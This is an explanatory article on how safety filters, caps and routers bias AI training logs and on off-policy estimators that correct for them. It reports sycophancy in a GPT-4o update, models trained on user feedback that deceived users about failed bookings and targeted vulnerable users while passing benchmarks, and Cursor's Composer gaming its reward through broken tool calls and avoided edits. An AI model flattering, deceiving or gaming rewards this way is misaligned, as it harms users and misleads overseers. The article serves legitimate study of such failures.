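Crimes reported by residents reduce this error because they enter the data regardless of where the officer is. Under the researchers' formula, the second district gets about 54% of patrols if reports carry half the weight in the data, and 71% if they carry 5%. These results assume that residents report crime in proportion to its true rate, which the researchers acknowledge is generous.

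Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction: if the officer spends 90% of days in one district, the system should discard 90% of the crimes the officer finds there. In simulations with data from Oakland, the corrected urn appeared to converge to the true ratio. The method needs occasional patrols in both districts, so it can't correct for a filter that blocks all of B, which is like a district no officer visits. A chatbot company could create a similar runaway loop by sending most of its reviewers to the topics where they have already logged the most failures.

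Repeated retraining also matters in recommendation systems. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt simulated 100 users choosing items on a platform. When the system trained only once, similar users' choices became slightly more alike than was ideal, then returned to the ideal level. When it retrained at every step, their choices kept growing more alike without becoming more useful to them. The unnecessary increase in similarity was generally largest for users who got less value from the platform.

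Chaney and colleagues also warn that tests on data recorded under an old system favour new systems that resemble it. They recommend that when companies record what users did, they at least record which system was running at the time.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI trained its flattering GPT-4o update partly on users' ratings, which it says can favour agreeable answers. Before the launch, the company ran A/B tests that gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A preference for agreeable answers could therefore raise the model's score both in training and in the tests meant to check it.

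The A/B results and most of OpenAI's offline evaluations were favourable, but none of the evaluations used to approve launches specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the model anyway because users in the A/B test had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

The episode is good evidence of feedback bias, because users' recorded approval was a poor guide to whether the answers were good for them. OpenAI is less certain about the cause, since the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own.

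The episode is not evidence that an earlier safety measure hid the problem. Users could see the flattery, and some rewarded it. OpenAI does not describe any filter, cap or router that removed flattering replies from its data.

Two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI changed the system prompt as an emergency intervention. It began rolling the model back the next day, which took about 24 hours, so there was little time for conversations to accumulate under the new prompt, and OpenAI does not report training on them. If it had kept the flawed model running with that prompt for months, then used the logs to train and judge its successor, the tendency to flatter could have remained in the weights unnoticed.

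### Training on feedback from simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when developers repeatedly train on user approval and filter out the harmful examples. The starting model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. In each round, it talked with simulated users, whose positive and negative ratings were used to train the next version with KTO, a method that trains on single replies labelled good or bad. The conversations covered emotional support, failed travel bookings, advice about risky choices and politics.

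When all the simulated users rewarded harmful behaviour, the models learned it within a few rounds. They encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, and told other users that failed bookings had succeeded.

The researchers then made only some users in the emotional-support setting vulnerable, meaning that those users would reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and give them this encouragement, while responding appropriately to nearly everyone else. This model scored the same as the original on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. A developer who read 100 of its conversations at random would, on average, find only two with vulnerable users.

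As a remedy, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini discard harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried several versions, including one that used the rejected replies as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but less than they had expected, and no version was clearly best. In the emotional-support and political settings, the filter removed much of the openly harmful material, but the models could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline cases it let through.

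In the booking setting, filtering also changed the model's harmful behaviour from lying about failed bookings to talking users out of booking at all, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. GPT-4o-mini often did not label this as harmful, so many of these conversations stayed in the training data and continued to earn good ratings.

Adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the emotional-support setting, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training mix. It did improve the model's scores on the public tests, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the remedy had worked.

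The study shows that filtering training data can replace an obvious failure with a subtler one, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in real products. Williams and colleagues used simulated users, and they acknowledge that some of the reactions were unrealistic. Their filter acted only on the training data, whereas a filter in a live product would also change what users see and therefore how they rate it.

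### A bias that spreads through comparisons

A model can also influence preference data through the replies it gives raters to compare. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, deliberately trained a model to answer certain prompts with either good replies that mentioned "AI" or poor ones that did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers by quality. Only the preferred answer contained the word in 41% of the resulting pairs, while only the rejected answer did in 0.12%. Human raters showed a similar pattern. A reward model trained on these pairs scored answers higher for containing the word, and reinforcement learning raised the share of answers that did from 19% to nearly 100%.

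The researchers tested whether collecting new preferences would correct this. In each round, they had GPT-4.1 rank the previous round's best model's answers to new prompts, and added these rankings to the old data. They then trained a new reward model on the combined data and used it to train the original model again. In the first three rounds, the share of answers with the word rose quickly towards 100%. It rose more slowly in the fourth round and much less in the fifth.

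The improvement came about because the models that wrote the new answers used the word almost every time. Both answers in a typical new pair contained it, so the choice between them no longer rewarded it. But answer quality also improved more slowly in the fifth round, because quality and the word had been so closely linked.

Restarting from the original model probably mattered as well. If a company kept training its latest model instead, comparisons between two answers with the same flaw would not train the model to avoid that flaw.

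Hahm and colleagues introduced the bias deliberately, and they leave open whether ordinary training links quality to an unwanted trait as strongly. But in another test, the bias spread when only 5% of the preference pairs favoured it.

### Composer and the discarded tool calls

The coding tool Cursor provides the clearest example of discarded data making a model worse in a live product. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. Each training cycle collects billions of tokens from users' interactions, converts the reactions into rewards, updates the model and tests it before release. A cycle takes about five hours, so the company can release several versions a day.

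Composer works by calling tools, for example to read a file or run a command. The company originally discarded training examples with invalid calls, so an invalid call could never receive a negative reward. As a result, Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

Broken calls can become more common even though a discarded example earns no reward. For illustration, suppose that on hard tasks the model makes a real attempt 90% of the time and a broken call 10% of the time. Real attempts usually fail, so each round of training halves the ratio of real attempts to broken calls. Over three rounds, the share of broken calls rises from 10% to 18%, then 31%, then 47%. None of this increase appears in the training data, because the pipeline discards every broken call.

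In the three-round example, B stayed constant because training neither rewarded nor penalised it. The Composer case shows that a failure missing from the data can also become more common when training penalises the alternatives. Cursor had discarded broken calls as part of ordinary data processing, not for safety, and it fixed the problem by counting them as negative examples. It does not report how common they had become.

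Composer's reward depended partly on the edits it made, which caused a second problem. The model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less often and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in real use than in a simulation, because real users want their work done. They report that training on live use made Composer 1.5's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the code and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. But users' reactions can correct a failure only if the company keeps the examples where it occurs.

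### What can break the loop

Hardt (2026) gives the strongest theoretical reason for optimism by showing, in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, that retraining can recover a signal that does not depend on the model, even if the model's influence on the data is much larger. For example, if clicks on a platform depend 90% on where an item appears and 10% on its quality, repeated retraining eventually ranks items by quality. When the model's influence is strong, this works only if developers control the scale of the model's predictions, either by penalising large values or by rescaling them after each round.

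He applies similar reasoning to language models trained partly on their own output. Let $P_t$ be the probabilities a model gives to the next word after round $t$, and $P^*$ the probabilities in fresh, high-quality data. If a share $\lambda$ of each training set comes from the latest model and the rest is fresh, then with unlimited data and perfect training

$$P_{t+1} - P^* = \lambda\,(P_t - P^*).$$

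With 10% fresh data, $\lambda$ is 0.9, and after 22 rounds the gap is less than a tenth of its original size. If the developer instead keeps all the old data and adds new data in the same proportions each round, the gap shrinks much more slowly, roughly in proportion to $t^{-0.1}$, so halving it takes about a thousand times as many rounds.

The result requires every relevant context to stay in the data, so it doesn't apply when a filter blocks a whole class of prompts. A filter that removes certain replies causes a different problem, because it makes the fresh data wrong. If the company collects new conversations with the same filter in place, retraining converges to the filtered record. In the three-round example, B would stay at 2% however much of this data the company collected. To reduce B, the company needs examples from outside the filter, such as drafts from paid testers or blocked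 drafts that someone has graded.

A fixed test set can at least reveal the problem. If the company had run the same prompts through every model without the filter, B would have shown up at about 2% each time. Developers can also replay old conversations with the new model. But a test reveals only the failures it covers. OpenAI had no launch evaluation for sycophancy, and the public tests that Williams and colleagues used missed the harm to vulnerable users. Developers can also weaken a test by repeatedly choosing whichever model scores best on it.

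Reports from outside the log can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. The expert testers' doubts about GPT-4o were one such warning, but OpenAI did not act on them in time. Reports help less when a filter blocks a failure completely, because the product's users never see it. People who use the model without that filter may still encounter the failure.

Even accurate reports may have little effect if the company only adds them to its training data. In the policing model, reports nearly corrected the patrols when they carried half the weight, but not when they carried 5%. A few hundred reports among millions of clicks would carry far less than 5%. A company can give reports more influence by letting them block a launch. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI committed to letting testers' concerns block launches even when A/B tests look good.

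## When can weighting the logs show what would have happened otherwise?

If an intervention lets a few cases through at random, the log contains a small sample of what it normally prevents, and developers can use that sample to estimate the rest. They can't do this when a filter blocks a failure every time, because the log then has no examples of that failure.

Suppose a product lets each session that reaches its turn cap continue with probability 1%. Of 10,000 sessions that reach the cap, 100 continue and 30 of those fail. Each continuing session stands for 100 sessions, so the company can estimate that 3,000 would have failed if all 10,000 had continued.

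The same reasoning can show how a different filter, router or model would have performed, if the logging policy gave each option a known, non-zero chance of being chosen. It is much harder to apply when each option is the text of a whole response.

### Inverse propensity scoring

Statisticians call this method inverse propensity scoring (IPS). Let $x_i$ be what the system knew at decision $i$ (here, the conversation prefix), $a_i$ the action it took (continue or stop) and $r_i$ the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise). The logging policy $\pi_0$ chose that action with probability $p_i = \pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)$. The target policy $\pi$, which the developer wants to evaluate, would choose it with probability $q_i = \pi(a_i \mid x_i)$. The target policy's estimated average outcome is

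$$\hat V_{\text{IPS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, r_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

If the target policy lets every session continue, a session that continued has a weight of 1/0.01 = 100 and a session that stopped has a weight of 0. The estimate is 30 × 100 / 10,000 = 0.3, or 3,000 failures in 10,000 sessions.

This estimate is correct on average if three conditions hold. The recorded probabilities must be right, every action the target policy might take must have had some chance of being chosen under the logging policy, and no unrecorded cause may have influenced both the action and the outcome. All three hold when the company itself chooses actions by lottery.

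The weakness of IPS is its variance, because 30 sessions determine the whole estimate. If $p$ is the chance of continuing, the standard error of the estimated number of failures is

$$\sqrt{\sum_{\text{continued}} \frac{(1-p)\, r_i^2}{p^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{30 \times 0.99}{0.01^2}} \approx 545,$$

which gives a 95% interval from about 1,930 to 4,070.

Some of this uncertainty comes from how many sessions happen to continue. If 110 had continued and 33 had failed, the plain estimate would be 3,300, although the failure rate would still be 30%. The self-normalised estimator avoids this by dividing by the total weight instead of the number of sessions:

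$$\hat V_{\text{SN}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, r_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

It gives 3,000 in both cases. In the original example its standard error is

$$10{,}000\,\sqrt{0.99 \times \frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{100}} \approx 456.$$

Self-normalising the weights introduces a slight bias in small samples. It usually reduces the variance, but not always (*Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference*, 2026).

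Letting more sessions continue through the lottery would also reduce the error, but it would expose more users to failures. *Double Clipping* (2023) notes that too much randomisation can make the product worse, while too little produces a few very large weights. If 10% of sessions continued, the self-normalised standard error would fall from 456 to 137, but about 300 users would experience a failure instead of 30.

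### Unequal chances and clipped weights

Weighting matters more when the chances differ. Suppose the product is more cautious with heated conversations than with calm ones.

| | Calm | Heated |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions that reach the cap | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Chance of continuing | 2% | 0.5% |
| Sessions that continue | 160 | 10 |
| Failures among them | 16 | 6 |
| Weight of each | 50 | 200 |
| Estimated failures if all had continued | 800 | 1,200 |

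Of the 170 sessions that continued, 22 (12.9%) failed. A developer who applied this rate to all 10,000 sessions would predict 1,294 failures, but the weighted estimate is 2,000. The weighted estimate has a standard error of 527, and the six heated failures account for 86% of its variance.

Clipping limits the influence of such cases by replacing each weight $w_i$ with $\min(w_i, M)$ for some maximum $M$. This reduces the variance but introduces bias. The last column below combines the two into a typical total error, assuming the true number of failures is 2,000.

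| Maximum weight | Estimated failures | Standard error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 527 | 527 |
| 150 | 1,700 | 417 | 513 |
| 100 | 1,400 | 314 | 677 |

Capping the weights at 150 helps slightly, but capping them at 100 does more harm than good. The developer has to choose a cap without knowing the true number. *Doubly robust off-policy evaluation with shrinkage* (2019) describes a more systematic method, which shrinks the weights to minimise a bound on the total error.

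When the outcome is a count of failures, clipping makes a safety intervention look less necessary than it is. The largest weights belong to the cases that the intervention made rarest, and reducing those weights can only lower the estimate of how many failures would have occurred without the intervention.

### The direct method and the doubly robust estimator

The direct method uses no weights. The developer trains a model $\hat r(x, a)$ to predict the outcome of each action in each context, then averages its predictions over the whole log:

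$$\hat V_{\text{DM}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{a} \pi(a \mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i, a).$$

These estimates are stable, but they are only as accurate as the predictions. In the example with calm and heated sessions, a model that left out tone would predict a 13% failure rate for both and give the wrong total of 1,294. A larger log would make that estimate more precise but would not correct it.

The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct method and uses weighting to correct its errors:

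$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \hat V_{\text{DM}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\big(r_i - \hat r(x_i, a_i)\big).$$

In the original example, every session continues with probability 1%, so each session that continued has a weight of 100. Suppose the model predicts 2,500 failures across all 10,000 sessions. For the 100 sessions that continued, it predicted 24 failures and 30 occurred. Weighting the six extra failures by 100 adds 600 to the prediction, so the corrected estimate is 3,100.

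The estimator is called doubly robust because it is unbiased if either the predictions or the weights are right. If the predictions are right, their errors average zero whatever the weights are, and if the weights are right, the correction removes any bias in the predictions. If both are slightly wrong, the estimate's error is the product of the two errors. Suppose the true failure rate is 30%, the weights are 10% too large and the predictions are 5 percentage points too high. IPS would be wrong by 3 points and the direct method by 5, but the doubly robust estimate would be wrong by only half a point.

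When a company runs the lottery itself, the weights are exact, and the quality of the model that predicts failures affects only the precision of the estimate. Plain IPS is the same as a doubly robust estimate whose model predicts no failure for any session. In the example, that prediction has an average squared error of 0.30. Predicting a 30% chance of failure for every session reduces the squared error to 0.21 and the standard error from 545 to 456, which is also the standard error with self-normalising. A model that used the text of each conversation to reduce the squared error to 0.15 would reduce the standard error to 385.

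*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) also requires developers to fit the prediction model and apply the correction on separate data. If they use the same data for both, the model's errors will look smaller than they are, and the correction will be too small. Developers can split the log in two, fit a model on each half, and correct each model with the other half.

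*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) concludes from benchmarks and two large real-world problems that the doubly robust method "virtually always improves" on inverse propensity scoring (IPS). The results for language models are more mixed.

### Why whole responses are harder

A session at the cap has two options, whereas a chatbot can write an enormous number of different replies. A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The weight for a whole response is therefore also a product. If a new model gives each token in a 200-token response 1.05 times the probability that the old model did, the weight is

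$$1.05^{200} \approx 17{,}000.$$

If the other responses in a log of 10,000 had weights near 1, this response would outweigh them all combined. If its ratio were 0.95 per token instead, its weight would be about 0.00004, and it would hardly count. According to *VESPO* (2026), the variance of these weights grows exponentially with the length of the response.

Measured ratios can be far more extreme. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) compares how a model answers competition mathematics problems on its first and second turns. The log ratio averaged 0.129 per token and 142 per response, and a log ratio of 142 corresponds to a weight of about $10^{62}$. The paper concludes that weighting whole responses is infeasible.

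In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tested the estimators on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. They tried to rank five versions of a system by quality, with GPT-5 as the reference judge.

| Method | Pairs of versions ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Self-normalised weighting | 38% |
| Weighting with stabilised weights | 47% |
| Doubly robust | 94.1% |
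| Direct method with newly generated responses | 94.4% |

Guessing would get 50% right. The doubly robust method did well because of its predictions, and the researchers concluded that the weighted correction added noise. These figures measure agreement with GPT-5 and might differ for human judges.

Making the weights more even did not solve the problem, though Landesberg and Narayan had expected it to. They measured evenness with the effective sample size, $(\sum_i w_i)^2 / \sum_i w_i^2$, which is the number of equally weighted cases that would be about as informative. Stabilising the weights raised it from under 1% of the log to over 80%, yet the rankings remained close to chance. Even weights do not guarantee that the log contains the right responses, and setting every weight to 1 would give a perfect score while correcting nothing. For versions that differed meaningfully from the old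 one, only 19% to 49% of the logged responses resembled what the new version would typically write. Landesberg and Narayan recommend at least 70%.

They also found that the probabilities were unreliable. For an exact copy of the old model, every weight should be 1 and the effective sample size should be 100% of the log, but they measured 26%.

### Weighting the decision instead of the text

One remedy is to treat the intervention, or the choice of model, as the action. The reply then counts as part of what happens after the action, so its length doesn't affect the weight.

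This can correct the router example from the first section, in which the better model looked worse because it received most of the hard questions. Suppose there are 1,000 questions of each kind and the router sends 90% of the hard ones and 10% of the easy ones to the large model. At the success rates in that example, the large model solves 540 hard questions and 95 easy ones. Dividing by the propensities gives

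$$\frac{540}{0.9} + \frac{95}{0.1} = 1{,}550,$$

or 77.5% of all 2,000 questions. The small model solves 40 hard questions and 810 easy ones, so the same calculation gives 40/0.1 + 810/0.9 = 1,300, or 65%. The weighted figures restore the correct order.

Weighting works here because the router's probabilities depend only on difficulty, which the log records. Frauen and colleagues consider it an open question whether, in practice, the prompt and other logged context are enough to explain a router's choices.

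Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, applied this approach to a deployed health coach. They left the language model unchanged and defined an action as the choice of which tool to use, if any, and whether to answer briefly or in detail. The system had not recorded the probability of each action, so they estimated it from the log. They clipped the weights at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of them. They also corrected for missing ratings by estimating how likely users were to rate each turn.

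The results show that the method can be used on real logs, but they are too uncertain to guide a product. Seven students took part and rated 280 turns. Of four policies, always using a tool had the highest overall score, 0.304 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.524), but the lowest score on a simpler measure that combined tool success with engagement. It also appeared to harm users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, but with seven people in four groups, at least one group had no more than one member.

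The researchers evaluated each turn separately and do not claim to have measured the effect on whole conversations. If the coach had used a tool on turn 3, the user might have asked something different on turn 4, but the log contains only the question that followed the original reply.

### Grouping similar responses

Treating the model as the action works only for models that were running when the log was made. To evaluate a new model from old responses, researchers need a way to make its text comparable with the old model's.

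Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, limiting the models to a short list of existing responses. They studied logs in which a model offers a ranked list of responses and a person reorders them, and estimated how often another model's top response would match the person's favourite. Their main idea was to weight the set of responses rather than the ordered list. With seven possible responses, there are 210 ordered lists of three but only 35 sets. If the person sees all seven, there is only one possible set, so its weight is exactly 1. Weighting sets requires that people's preferences do not depend on the order in which they see the responses.

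The study tested the estimators on 500 prompts with seven responses each. Phi-3 was the logging model, and the target moved in steps from Phi-3 to Llama 3. Set-based weighting was the most accurate when people ranked more than two responses, and plain IPS was the least accurate for every list length. The direct method did well with two responses because most of the true values were close to 0.5, so a constant guess would also have worked. The study showed that human feedback on one model can be informative about another. However, it did not test the problem of long text, because both models only assigned probabilities to seven fixed responses per prompt and did not write new ones.

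Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data*, sort responses into a small number of groups that represent broad strategies. Their method, PolicyLift, has three steps:

1. A neural network learns groups that predict the outcome and occur in many different contexts.
2. The direct method estimates which group works best in each context, considering only groups that the old system produced often enough there.
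3. The old system writes new responses until one belongs to the chosen group. If 5% of its responses do, this takes 20 attempts on average.

The third step keeps the estimate valid because the responses within each group have the same mix as in the log, whereas a new model could write different and worse ones. The step also prevents PolicyLift from finding a good response that the old system would never write.

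On a benchmark of personalised text about films, PolicyLift raised the average reward from 0.103 to 0.236, where the rewards came from a simulator trained on real users' responses. The quality of the groups mattered more than the choice of estimator. With the learned groups, the average reward rose by 0.133 using the direct method, 0.109 using the doubly robust estimator and 0.103 using IPS. With random groups and the direct method, it rose by only 0.012.

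Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, use degrees of similarity instead of fixed groups. They start with human labels for an old model's responses and unlabelled responses from a new model. AI judges score both, and the human labels reveal how wrong the judges were about each old response. The method then corrects the new model's average score, giving more weight to the judges' errors on old responses that resemble the new ones:

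$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat g(\tilde z_j) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\big(g(z_i) - \hat g(z_i)\big).$$

Here $\tilde z_j$ is a new prompt and response, $z_i$ is an old one, $g$ is the human label and $\hat g$ is the judges' score. The form is doubly robust, but the weights come from comparing the texts' meanings rather than from token probabilities. The researchers represent each text as a point in space, with texts of similar meaning close together. They then choose the weights that best match the old responses to the new ones, using optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another with as little movement as possible.

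The table shows how closely several methods estimated a model's win rate against other models. The numbers are average absolute errors, so 0.05 means the estimates were off by 5 percentage points on average.

| Method | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weighting | 0.273 | 0.414 | 0.272 |
| Doubly robust with probability ratios | 0.125 | 0.088 | 0.065 |
| Judges' scores with an unweighted correction | 0.139 | 0.086 | 0.075 |
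| OTROPE | 0.103 | 0.049 | 0.010 |

The advantage is clear for the two GPT models. It is less certain for Claude, where OTROPE's error had a standard deviation of 0.077 across ten runs. The two methods based on probability ratios were also at a disadvantage, because the models' token probabilities were unavailable and a classifier had to estimate the ratios.

OTROPE assumes that the judges make similar errors on similar texts. But two replies about a medicine could differ only in the dose, which is safe in one and fatal in the other. A human label on the safe reply would be a poor guide to the judges' error on the dangerous one. The method also covers only single exchanges, and Xiang and colleagues leave longer conversations to future work.

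### Using weights in training

The same estimators can guide training as well as evaluation. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) adapted the doubly robust estimator to preference pairs. The adapted estimator estimates the probability that people prefer a new model's response to one from the old model that produced the data. It needs a preference model to predict which of two responses people will choose, and the probability that the old model would write each logged response.

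One experiment tested the claim of double robustness by deliberately making the preference model, the old model's probabilities, or both inaccurate. A small language model wrote film reviews, and a sentiment classifier that favoured positive reviews supplied the preferences. The true probability that the new model's review would win was 0.681. The experiment replaced the preference model's predictions with random numbers, and took the old model's probabilities from a version without the relevant training. When both were inaccurate, the error in the estimated probability was large and barely improved beyond 800 examples. The error was much smaller when either one was left intact, and close to zero at 1,500 examples when both were.

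Xu and colleagues then trained models to maximise this estimate. On a summarisation task, a judge based on GPT-4o preferred their model's summaries to those from seven variants of DPO in 57.5% to 98.5% of comparisons. The gains were smaller in dialogue. With a Bradley–Terry preference model, their method won 57% of comparisons against PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and performed about as well as DPO. In practice they had to clip the weights. Their theory requires the weights to have an upper limit, but for long responses that limit could be so high that the guarantee means little.

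Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, address a problem that arises during training. People label responses from the starting model, but reinforcement learning gradually changes how the model writes, so the reward model has to score text unlike its training data. The researchers pause the training, retrain the reward model on the same pairs with new weights and then continue. The weight on each pair's loss is

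$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l \mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the current model, $\pi_1$ is the starting model, and $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the preferred and rejected responses. Pairs that the current model would be more likely to write therefore count for more.

On a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter language model, this raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6%. A larger reward model, rather than people, judged the summaries.

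The weights probably account for only part of the improvement. If two 200-token responses each had a ratio of 1.05 per token, the pair would have a weight of about 300 million. To limit such weights, the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001, which alone reduces 300 million to 1.02. They also changed the drift penalty to measure drift from the most recent model instead of the starting model. In a separate test with one run per method, ordinary PPO had a win rate of 59.6%. Changing only the penalty raised it to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%, so about two-thirds of the gain came without reweighting.

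### A changed model and a changed intervention

The studies by Bhargava, Xu, Ackermann, Xiang, Schweisthal and their colleagues all correct for a change in how the system responds, but none tests what would have happened under a different turn cap, filter or safety router. Ozolcer and Bae come closer, because they evaluate decisions that the product makes around an unchanged language model.

The two corrections need different information. To correct for a changed model, a developer compares how likely the old and new models are to write the logged responses, and takes the logged prompts as given. If a cap stopped every logged conversation at turn 10, this comparison cannot show what users would have asked on turn 11. To correct for a changed intervention, the developer needs to know how likely the intervention was to act in each case, for example that a conversation had a 1% chance of continuing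 past the cap. This estimates how the old model would have behaved in the extra turns.

A company that wants to release a new model without the cap needs both corrections, so it multiplies the two weights. A session that continued past the cap starts with a weight of 100. If it contains ten more replies and the new model is twice as likely as the old one to write each of them, the weight becomes $100 \times 2^{10} = 102{,}400$. The 100 sessions that continued gave a usable estimate for the old model, but they would provide almost no reliable evidence about the new one.

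Even for the old model, the estimate of 3,000 failures applies only while users still expect the cap, because expecting it affects how they use the turns before it.

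## What can be learned where the intervention left no comparable cases?

Weighting cannot help when a fixed cap stops every session or a filter always blocks a certain kind of reply, because the missing cases then have zero probability of appearing in the logs. Developers can learn about them only by adding assumptions or outside evidence.

### Two worlds with the same log

Suppose a filter blocks 10% of replies and the company doesn't keep the blocked drafts. Of the 90% that reach users, 0.1% are failures. If all the blocked drafts were harmless, the failure rate across all replies, blocked or not, would be 0.09%. If half of them were harmful, it would be 5.09%. Both cases produce the same log, so no calculation on the log can distinguish them, however many conversations it contains.

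Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) gives no warning of this. The blocked replies never enter its sum, so it returns 0.09% in both worlds. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, derived the size of the error. Let $\mathcal{U}(x)$ be the actions that the logging policy never takes in context $x$, and $\delta(x,a)$ the average outcome of action $a$ there. The bias for a target policy $\pi$ is

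$$-\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{a \in \mathcal{U}(x)} \pi(a \mid x)\,\delta(x,a)\Big].$$

If the target policy releases everything, the bias in the second world is −0.1 × 50%, or −5 percentage points.

The direction of the error depends on how the developer scores outcomes, because IPS in effect gives every missing case a zero. The blocked drafts count as perfect if a failure scores −1 and a good reply 0, but as failures if a failure scores 0 and a good reply 1. In one of the researchers' experiments, shifting the rewards from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] made IPS perform much worse.

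Training on estimates that count unsupported actions as zero reward can select a bad policy, even with infinite data. Sachdeva and colleagues give an example with rewards between −1 and 0, where a good policy averages −0.1 and a bad one averages −0.7. If the bad policy takes unsupported actions at least 60% of the time, the zeros can raise its estimate to −0.1 or higher, and the algorithm may choose it.

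Developers can at least measure how much is missing. The researchers define the target policy's support divergence as its total probability of taking unsupported actions. They proved that this probability and the average weight in the log add up to 1 in expectation. In the filter example, the weights average 0.9, which gives the correct support divergence of 0.1, meaning that a tenth of the target policy's decisions have no counterpart in the log.

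### Three responses to deficient support

Sachdeva and colleagues compare three ways to learn from such a log:

- **Restrict the actions.** The new policy may never do what the old one never did. A new filter would have to block everything the old filter always blocked.
- **Extrapolate the reward.** The developer fills in the missing outcomes, either with the worst possible value or with a model's predictions. The doubly robust estimator does the latter automatically.
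- **Restrict the policies.** The new policy may take unsupported actions, but only up to a total probability $\kappa$. If $\kappa$ is 1%, the missing cases can bias the estimated failure rate by at most one percentage point.

They tested these methods on image-classification and credit-card data, after removing every action that the logging policy took less than 1% of the time. Restricting the actions did poorly, probably because the best action was often among those removed. The doubly robust estimator and restricting the policies both did well on both datasets. When the prediction model had fewer input features, the doubly robust estimator got much worse, but restricting the policies was unaffected because it uses no such model. They recommend restricting the policies for most practical uses.

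These methods all choose a policy without relying too much on the gap, but they don't fill it. A company that wants to remove the filter in the example needs information about 10% of its traffic, so a limit of 1% rules out the change it is considering. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) proposes trying only the missing actions in live use, which means collecting new data.

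### When the risk triggers the safeguard

Even where the log contains both protected and unprotected conversations, the two groups may not be comparable. Medical researchers call this problem confounding by indication. Doctors give a drug to the patients who seem to need it most, so those who take it can do worse than those who don't, even if the drug helps. Similarly, a safety router acts because a conversation already looks risky.

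*What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) writes out the resulting error for a simple case, in which a hidden cause $U$ affects the outcome but not the benefit of treatment. If $T = 1$ when the safeguard acts and $\tau$ is its true effect, the difference in the log is

$$\tau + \gamma\,\big(\mathbb{E}[U \mid T=1] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid T=0]\big),$$

where $\gamma$ is the strength of the hidden cause. Suppose a careful model lowers the chance of a bad reply by 5 percentage points in every conversation, and a user in crisis raises it by 20. If 60% of the rerouted conversations and 10% of the others involve a crisis, the log shows −5 + 20 × (0.6 − 0.1) = +5 points. The careful model appears to make replies worse.

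The pneumonia study had the same problem with the opposite result, because the extra care made asthma look protective.

Recording more information solves only part of the problem. A router with fixed rules always makes the same decision on the same inputs, so among conversations with identical inputs, either all are rerouted or none are. Recording those inputs removes the confounding but leaves no comparable cases, a problem called deficient support. When people make the decision, as when users accept or ignore ChatGPT's suggestion to take a break, there are usually similar cases in both groups, but the log doesn't include their reasons.

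Users' aims also affect both what they ask and which answers they prefer. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) identifies this as a form of confounding in reward modelling. For example, someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot is more likely both to trigger the filter and to praise a harmful answer.

*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) states two standard conditions for ranking models from human preferences. Every pair of models must have some chance of being compared, and for a given prompt, whether a label is missing must not depend on the preference. If these conditions fail, the paper concludes that "no method can guarantee unbiased estimation" without further assumptions or information.

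### Bounds instead of a single number

The economist Charles Manski developed a way to report what the data imply without those assumptions. It is called partial identification, and its answer is a range. In the filter example, let $b$ be the unknown failure rate among blocked replies. The true rate is

$$0.9 \times 0.1\% + 0.1 \times b.$$

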